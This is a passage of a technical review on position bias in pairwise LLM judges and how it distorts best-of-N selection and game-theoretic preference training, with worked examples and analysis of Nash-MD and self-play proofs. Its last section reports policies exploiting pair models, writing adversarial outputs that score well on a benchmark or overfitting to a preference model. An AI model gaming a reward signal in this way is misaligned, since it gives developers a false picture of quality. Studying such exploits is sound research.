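Whitehouse and colleagues provide a matched comparison by training a second kind of judge on the same 22,000 pairs, starting from the same Llama models. This judge reads one response, reasons about it and gives it a score from 0 to 10. Training needs no human scores, because the judge is rewarded when it gives the better response in a pair the higher score.

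The single-response judge can't contradict itself, but it can give both responses the same score. The 8-billion-parameter version did so on 9.4% of PPE Correctness pairs, while the paired judge trained with the consistency reward changed its verdict on 28.7%. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the single-response judge does better under a strict measure, in which a paired judge must be right in both orders and ties count as errors. Much of its lead comes from the measure. Giving half credit for both contradictions and ties changes the picture:

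| Benchmark and model size | Paired, strict | Single, strict | Paired, half credit | Single, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B | 43.9% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 45.4% | 57.7% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

The 70B paired judge was trained on both orders without the consistency reward. With half credit, single scoring is slightly better for the small model and slightly worse for the large one. The JudgeBench differences are a few points on 350 pairs, so this experiment gives little reason to think that either format is better in general. The strict measure is still the right one for a developer who can use only definite, consistent verdicts.

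Direct comparison has a clearer advantage on the Lean proofs, though the results are less consistent. In the tests by Ulusan and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over the two orders, was 64% when it compared proofs and 49% when it scored them separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68% and 62%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with separate scoring, at 51% against 46%. Ties counted as errors under separate scoring and were probably common. One judge, Skywork-Critic-8B, had an accuracy of exactly zero, which is easier to explain by equal or unusable scores than by a wrong ranking of every pair.

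Developers can reduce ties by sampling several scores for each response and averaging them, since two averages are less likely to be equal than two single scores. Whitehouse and colleagues found that this lowered the tie rate and raised accuracy at both model sizes. Averaging multiplies the number of tokens needed, but separate scoring starts with fewer than paired judging in both orders. Their single-response judge typically generated 300 to 400 tokens of reasoning per response, and most of their paired judges generated about 500 per comparison. Judging one pair therefore takes 600 to 800 tokens with separate scores and about 1,000 with a paired judge run in both orders. For 16 responses, separate scoring takes about 5,000 to 6,000 tokens, while comparing every pair in both orders takes about 120,000.

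## How order effects mislead selection and policy training

Without these repairs, a judge's order effects carry over to everything that relies on its judgments. The simplest use is picking the best of several responses. With a pair model, a knockout takes the least compute. It keeps the best response so far and compares it with the next, as LLM-Blender's faster method does, but runs each comparison in only one order.

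### Knockouts

Suppose the program always puts the current best in the slot the judge favors. A challenger then has to be better by more than |S| to replace it, so the first sample survives every match in which |S| exceeds |A|, even when the challenger is better.

Suppose four responses score 0.3, 1.2, 2.1 and 3.0, the program compares them in that order, and the current winner's slot gives it an advantage of 1. The second response scores only 0.9 more than the first, so the first stays. The third scores 1.8 more than the first and replaces it. The fourth scores only 0.9 more than the third and loses, so the program returns the second-best response.

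This error is limited if the judge's score is the difference between the two responses' scores plus a constant slot advantage S. When the best response has its match, it either wins, or loses to a response that scores within |S| of it. No later challenger can win after that, so the program's choice scores at most |S| below the best response.

Giving the challenger the favored slot does more harm. A challenger can then win while being up to |S| worse than the current best, and these losses add up from one comparison to the next. If the same four responses arrive in the opposite order, each challenger is 0.9 worse than the current best but still wins, so the program returns the worst of the four.

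Developers need to know which slot a judge favors. Suppose a judge with a slot part of −4.7, Zhang and colleagues' estimate for Claude-Haiku-4.5, compares 16 random samples in a knockout, and their score differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. If the current best is always in the favored second slot, the first sample wins the knockout 92% of the time. If the current best is always in the first slot, the last sample wins about 99% of the time. Without an order effect, each sample would win 6% of the time. Even a slot advantage of 1 raises the first sample's chance to 18% when the current best has the favored slot.

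An AI agent that revises its own skills runs something close to a knockout. In *EvoGuard* (2026), a pair model chooses between a skill's old version (the parent) and its new version (the child). Before training, the model answered "A" on 72% of prompts and chose the same skill after a swap on only 55.6% of pairs. Those figures fit a model that chose A in both orders on about 44% of pairs and B in both orders on almost none. If the parent were always labeled A, it would win every pair in that 44%.

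After training on pairs in random order, the model chose the same skill on 98.3% of pairs when the order was swapped. Shuffling helped much less in the work of Whitehouse and colleagues, but the pairs in this swap test were probably easier. The trained model was right on 95.0% of these validation pairs, and on 86.3% of the parent-child pairs it is used to compare in practice.

A judge's reliability can also vary with the set of candidates. *AesRM* (2026), which develops a reward model for the look of generated videos, found that an existing model, UniRM, gave conflicting verdicts across the two presentation orders on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another. The candidates in best-of-N selection come from a single policy and tend to resemble one another, so a benchmark with clearer differences will understate the problem.

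If a developer runs each match in both orders and keeps the current best when the verdicts conflict, the challenger still wins only if it leads by more than |S|. A single run with the current best in the favored slot has the same threshold, so the second run only saves the developer from having to know which slot is favored. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the threshold.

### Policy training as a game

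At worst, order effects make a knockout tournament return a poor response from the samples it was given. In policy training, they can also change what the policy writes, because it can learn to produce responses that benefit from their position in the comparison.

One way to train against a pair model is to have two policies play a game. Both respond to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the model's probability that its response wins. Researchers use games like this partly because they can handle cyclic preferences.

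A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. Subtracting half of that number from each payoff gives an equivalent zero-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3, then at equilibrium both players give each response a third of the time. Every response then wins half its comparisons on average, so neither player can gain by switching.

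Munos and colleagues assume antisymmetry to get a constant-sum game between two policies. If the first policy wins with probability p, the second policy's payoff is 1 − p. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that an equilibrium exists. They want the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent.

Antisymmetry also fixes every policy's win rate against itself at 1/2, and the convergence proof for the Nash-MD algorithm relies on this. Nash-MD trains the policy against a blend of itself and its starting point. The bound on the policy's distance from the equilibrium includes the blend's win rate against itself minus the equilibrium policy's win rate against the blend. The first win rate is 1/2, and the second is at least 1/2 after adjusting for the drift penalty, so this term never increases the bound. If an order effect raised the first win rate to 0.6, the term could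 be positive and the proof would fail.

Their implementation doesn't guarantee antisymmetry. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists their pair model and PairRM's predecessor among several that lack the guarantee. The pair model reads both summaries in one prompt, and the published formulas always put the learner's response first. The training formula also puts the preferred summary first in every example. A network trained exactly as written could learn to output 1 every time, but this one was right on about 78% of test pairs, so the code presumably varied the order.

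The final evaluation doesn't show whether the order of the responses mattered. PaLM 2 Large judged 14 policies against each other, and the two published win rates for each pair add up to exactly 1. Separate estimates from 2,000 samples would rarely do that, so the researchers probably calculated one rate from the other. The table would then look antisymmetric even if swapping the responses didn't always reverse the judge's preference.

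### Why one policy can play both sides

Training two policies against each other is often unstable and requires keeping two large models in memory. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses antisymmetry to remove the second policy.

Their argument is easier to follow with centered preferences, u(a,b) = P(a,b) − 1/2, for which antisymmetry means u(a,b) = −u(b,a). For two policies, u(π,σ) is the average of u(a,b) when π writes the first response and σ the second.

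They first prove that the game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. Suppose the policies p and q form an equilibrium, with p in the first role and q in the second. Antisymmetry makes the roles interchangeable, so q in the first role and p in the second is also an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, pairing the first player's strategy from one equilibrium with the second player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium, so p against p is one.

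They then prove that one policy can find this equilibrium by playing itself. The proof uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss in the long run is no higher than that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. It imagines two players and shows by induction that they never differ:

1. Both players start with the same policy, π.
2. If the first player used a policy σ instead, its loss would be −u(σ,π). If the second player did so, its loss would be u(π,σ).
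3. By antisymmetry, these losses are equal for every σ.
4. Both players run the same algorithm on the same losses, so they make the same update and again have the same policy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat in every round, so the players always match and training needs only one of them.

Step 3 fails without antisymmetry. The second loss minus the first is u(π,σ) + u(σ,π), which is twice the slot part. If this difference is the same for every σ, standard algorithms still make the same update, because adding a constant to every loss doesn't change which policy is better. If it varies with σ, the two players' policies can differ after the first round, and we can no longer use one player in place of the other.

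Two separately trained players would still reach an equilibrium on average, as long as the second player's payoff is the negative of the first's. But that equilibrium would belong to a game in which the advantage from a response's slot counts toward winning.

Swamy and colleagues describe preference functions as antisymmetric by construction, even though they allow the preferences to come from a prompted language model. They rescale a probability P to 2P − 1, which is antisymmetric only if the probabilities for the two orders already sum to 1. Their experiments don't test this assumption, because they used formulas to generate preferences between the behaviors of simulated robots. In one experiment they reversed preferences at random, and their method did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks, but those errors didn't depend on the order of the two behaviors.

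### A learner that always goes first

A small example shows how a fixed slot can teach a policy the wrong response. Suppose the pair model gives these centered preferences:

| Learner's response (first slot) | Opponent gives a | Opponent gives b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a beats b 80% of the time when a comes first, and b beats a 60% of the time when b comes first. The antisymmetric part, calculated here from centered preferences instead of log-odds, is A(a,b) = (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.1, so a is the better response. But a learner that is always in the first slot does best by always giving b, because b makes its win probability 0.1 higher than a does, whether the opponent gives a or b.

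This happens because b gains more from the order than a does. The slot part is 0 for two copies of a, 0.2 for a and b, and 0.4 for two copies of b, so each b adds 0.2. The learner in effect maximizes quality plus what its own response adds to the slot part. That sum is 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 for a and 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 for b.

If a policy plays against itself and the reward model scores every response in the first slot, the game is no longer constant-sum, because the two payoffs add up to 1 plus twice the slot part. Two copies of a get 0.5 each and two copies of b get 0.9 each, so both sides gain by switching to b, the worse response.

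A developer could detect this during training by tracking the policy's average reward against its own samples. Under antisymmetry, that average stays at 1/2 however good the policy becomes. If the learner's response always comes first, the average is 1/2 plus the average slot part, so in this example it would climb from 0.5 to 0.9 as the policy switched from a to b.

### Random slots

Choosing the learner's slot at random for each comparison solves the problem. When the learner gives x in the second slot and the opponent gives y in the first, the learner's centered reward is −u(y,x). Averaged over the two slots, the reward is

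½[u(x,y) − u(y,x)] = A(x,y)

In the example, a now earns 0 against a and 0.1 against b, while b earns −0.1 against a and 0 against b. The learner does best by choosing a, whichever response the opponent chooses.

The drawback is that choosing the slot at random adds S² to the variance of the reward, which is A + S in one slot and A − S in the other. Two copies of b should tie, but the reward is 0.4 or −0.4, a variance of 0.16. Averaging 16 independent comparisons reduces the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.1.

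Running both orders removes this noise but uses two runs on one opponent. Those runs could instead compare the response with two different opponents, each in a random slot. If V is the variance of A across opponents, using one opponent in both orders leaves a variance of V, while using two opponents leaves (V + S²)/2, with S² averaged over opponents. Running both orders is therefore better when S² is larger than V, which is likely when the judge has a strong order effect and the policy's samples are similar.

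*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares samples in both orders during policy training. In its full version, each of n samples receives its average score over 2(n − 1) comparisons, which takes 56 runs for 8 samples. A reduced version compares the other samples only with one chosen sample, the pivot, and takes 14 runs. The number of runs is a serious constraint. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training took about six times as long when each sample was rewarded by its win rate against the rest of its group as when samples were scored separately.

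Slots don't need to be randomized if the order effect is the same for every pair. Training algorithms usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the group average. If the order effect adds 0.2 to every reward, it also adds 0.2 to the average, and the two cancel. An effect that depends only on the opponent's response also cancels if every sample faces the same opponents. An effect that depends on the policy's response doesn't cancel, and the policy can exploit it.

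Some methods leave out the baseline. Jia and colleagues draw the reference response at random from the sample's own group and skip the usual normalization, because the +1 and −1 rewards should then average zero. The zero average requires antisymmetry. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response comes first on 30% of pairs and is consistent on the rest. If the sample receiving the reward is always first, the average reward is +0.3. Even if that excess were the same for every sample, it would make the updates noisier.

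A constant order effect in log-odds shifts win probabilities by different amounts, which can matter when the reward is an average win rate. If the antisymmetric part is a score difference, a better response still has a higher win rate against every opponent, so the ranking stays the same. Otherwise, the ranking may change. Suppose x has log-odds of 0.5 against each of two opponents, while y has 4 against one and −1.5 against the other. Their average win rates are 62% and 58%. If the learner's responses appear in a slot that lowers their log-odds by 2, the averages become 18% and 46%, and y looks better.

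### Games without antisymmetry

Much of the theory still assumes antisymmetry. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), which gives a later algorithm for the same game, includes it in the definition of a preference. Shi and colleagues instead study games whose payoff is a distorted version of the true preference. If people prefer a to b with probability t, the first player receives Ψ(t) for some function Ψ, and the second player receives −Ψ(t). The game is still zero-sum, but the two roles may no longer be interchangeable.

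The first result covers the case where one response beats every other. The first player's only equilibrium policy is then to give that response, provided that Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) when t is above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) when t is below it. For a pair model, it is enough that every self-comparison gives exactly 1/2 and that the verdicts are right in both orders, even if their strengths differ between orders.

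The earlier example fails both requirements, since b scores 0.4 against itself and 0.1 against the better response, a. The correct policy gives a every time, but changing only u(b,b) to 0 doesn't produce it. With that change, the equilibrium policy for the first slot gives b 75% of the time, while the one for the second slot gives a 75% of the time. A single policy playing itself, with its reward always taken from the first slot, settles on giving a 75% of the time.

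The requirement is stricter when no response beats all the others. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it, such as a three-way cycle that beats every other response. Shi and colleagues prove that, if Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the learner is certain to stay within this set only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

Subtracting Ψ(1/2) from every payoff turns this condition into antisymmetry.

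Their proof suggests a simple example of what can go wrong. Responses a, b and c beat one another in a cycle, and each beats d. An order effect distorts the payoffs within the cycle, so the learner gets 0.1 for a win there and −0.3 for a loss, while d loses by only 0.05 to each of them. Against an opponent that mixes a, b and c evenly, each of those three gets (0 + 0.1 − 0.3)/3, or about −0.07, while d gets −0.05. The learner's equilibrium policy is always to give d, even though every other response beats it.

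A game can also stop being constant-sum when each policy's objective depends on its bad outcomes as well as its average one. Suppose two policies each win half the time, and each is scored only on the worst half of its outcomes. Both payoffs are then 0, so they add up to 0 instead of 1. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of such objectives, one policy playing itself can still find the equilibrium.

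That proof also starts from P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. Horwitz and colleagues say this holds because the preference model outputs probabilities, but the 0.8 and 0.6 in the earlier example are both valid probabilities and add up to 1.4.

Players with different preferences can also both gain. In *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, Vojnović (2026) studies agents that each have their own antisymmetric preferences and compare their responses with other agents' responses. If each agent is also penalized for drifting from its own fixed starting policy, the agents generally settle on different policies, but the outcome is still unique if the penalties are large enough.

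A developer can avoid the problem by building antisymmetry into the payoff. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) define the payoff as the probability that *a* beats *b* minus the probability that *b* beats *a*, so a tie counts as zero. They use it to choose between AI agents, not to train a policy. If a developer runs a pair model in both orders, the same formula gives twice the antisymmetric part of the model's output.

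### Evidence from trained policies

There is little direct evidence that an order-dependent judge harms the policy trained on it. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* warns that such a judge gives "a spurious reward signal entangled with input ordering", but supports this only with the judge's accuracy in each order. Xu and colleagues randomize the order when they collect rewards and say that this reduces the effect on the policy, but their analysis of order also measures only the accuracy of judges.

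Some policies have exploited a pair model, though not necessarily through its order effects. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a policy trained with a pair model learned to write adversarial outputs that scored well on a benchmark. A policy trained with a judge that scored one response at a time, and so had no order effects to exploit, did much the same.

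Munos and colleagues suspect that one of their policies also exploited the preference model. They trained it only against the fixed starting policy. In the final evaluation it beat that policy 94% of the time, but it won only 15% of comparisons with a policy trained on a scalar reward. They suggest that it overfitted to its one opponent. It may also have exploited the fixed slot its responses occupied in training, but policies trained by other versions of the game had the same slot and did much better, so the slot can't be the whole explanation.

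A cleaner experiment would train three policies with the same judge and prompts, placing the learner's response first in one run, second in another and in random slots in the third. People, or a judge not used in training, would then compare the results. Until someone publishes such a test, the case for random slots rests on the theory and on the measured order effects of judges. That case is still strong because random slots need no extra runs.
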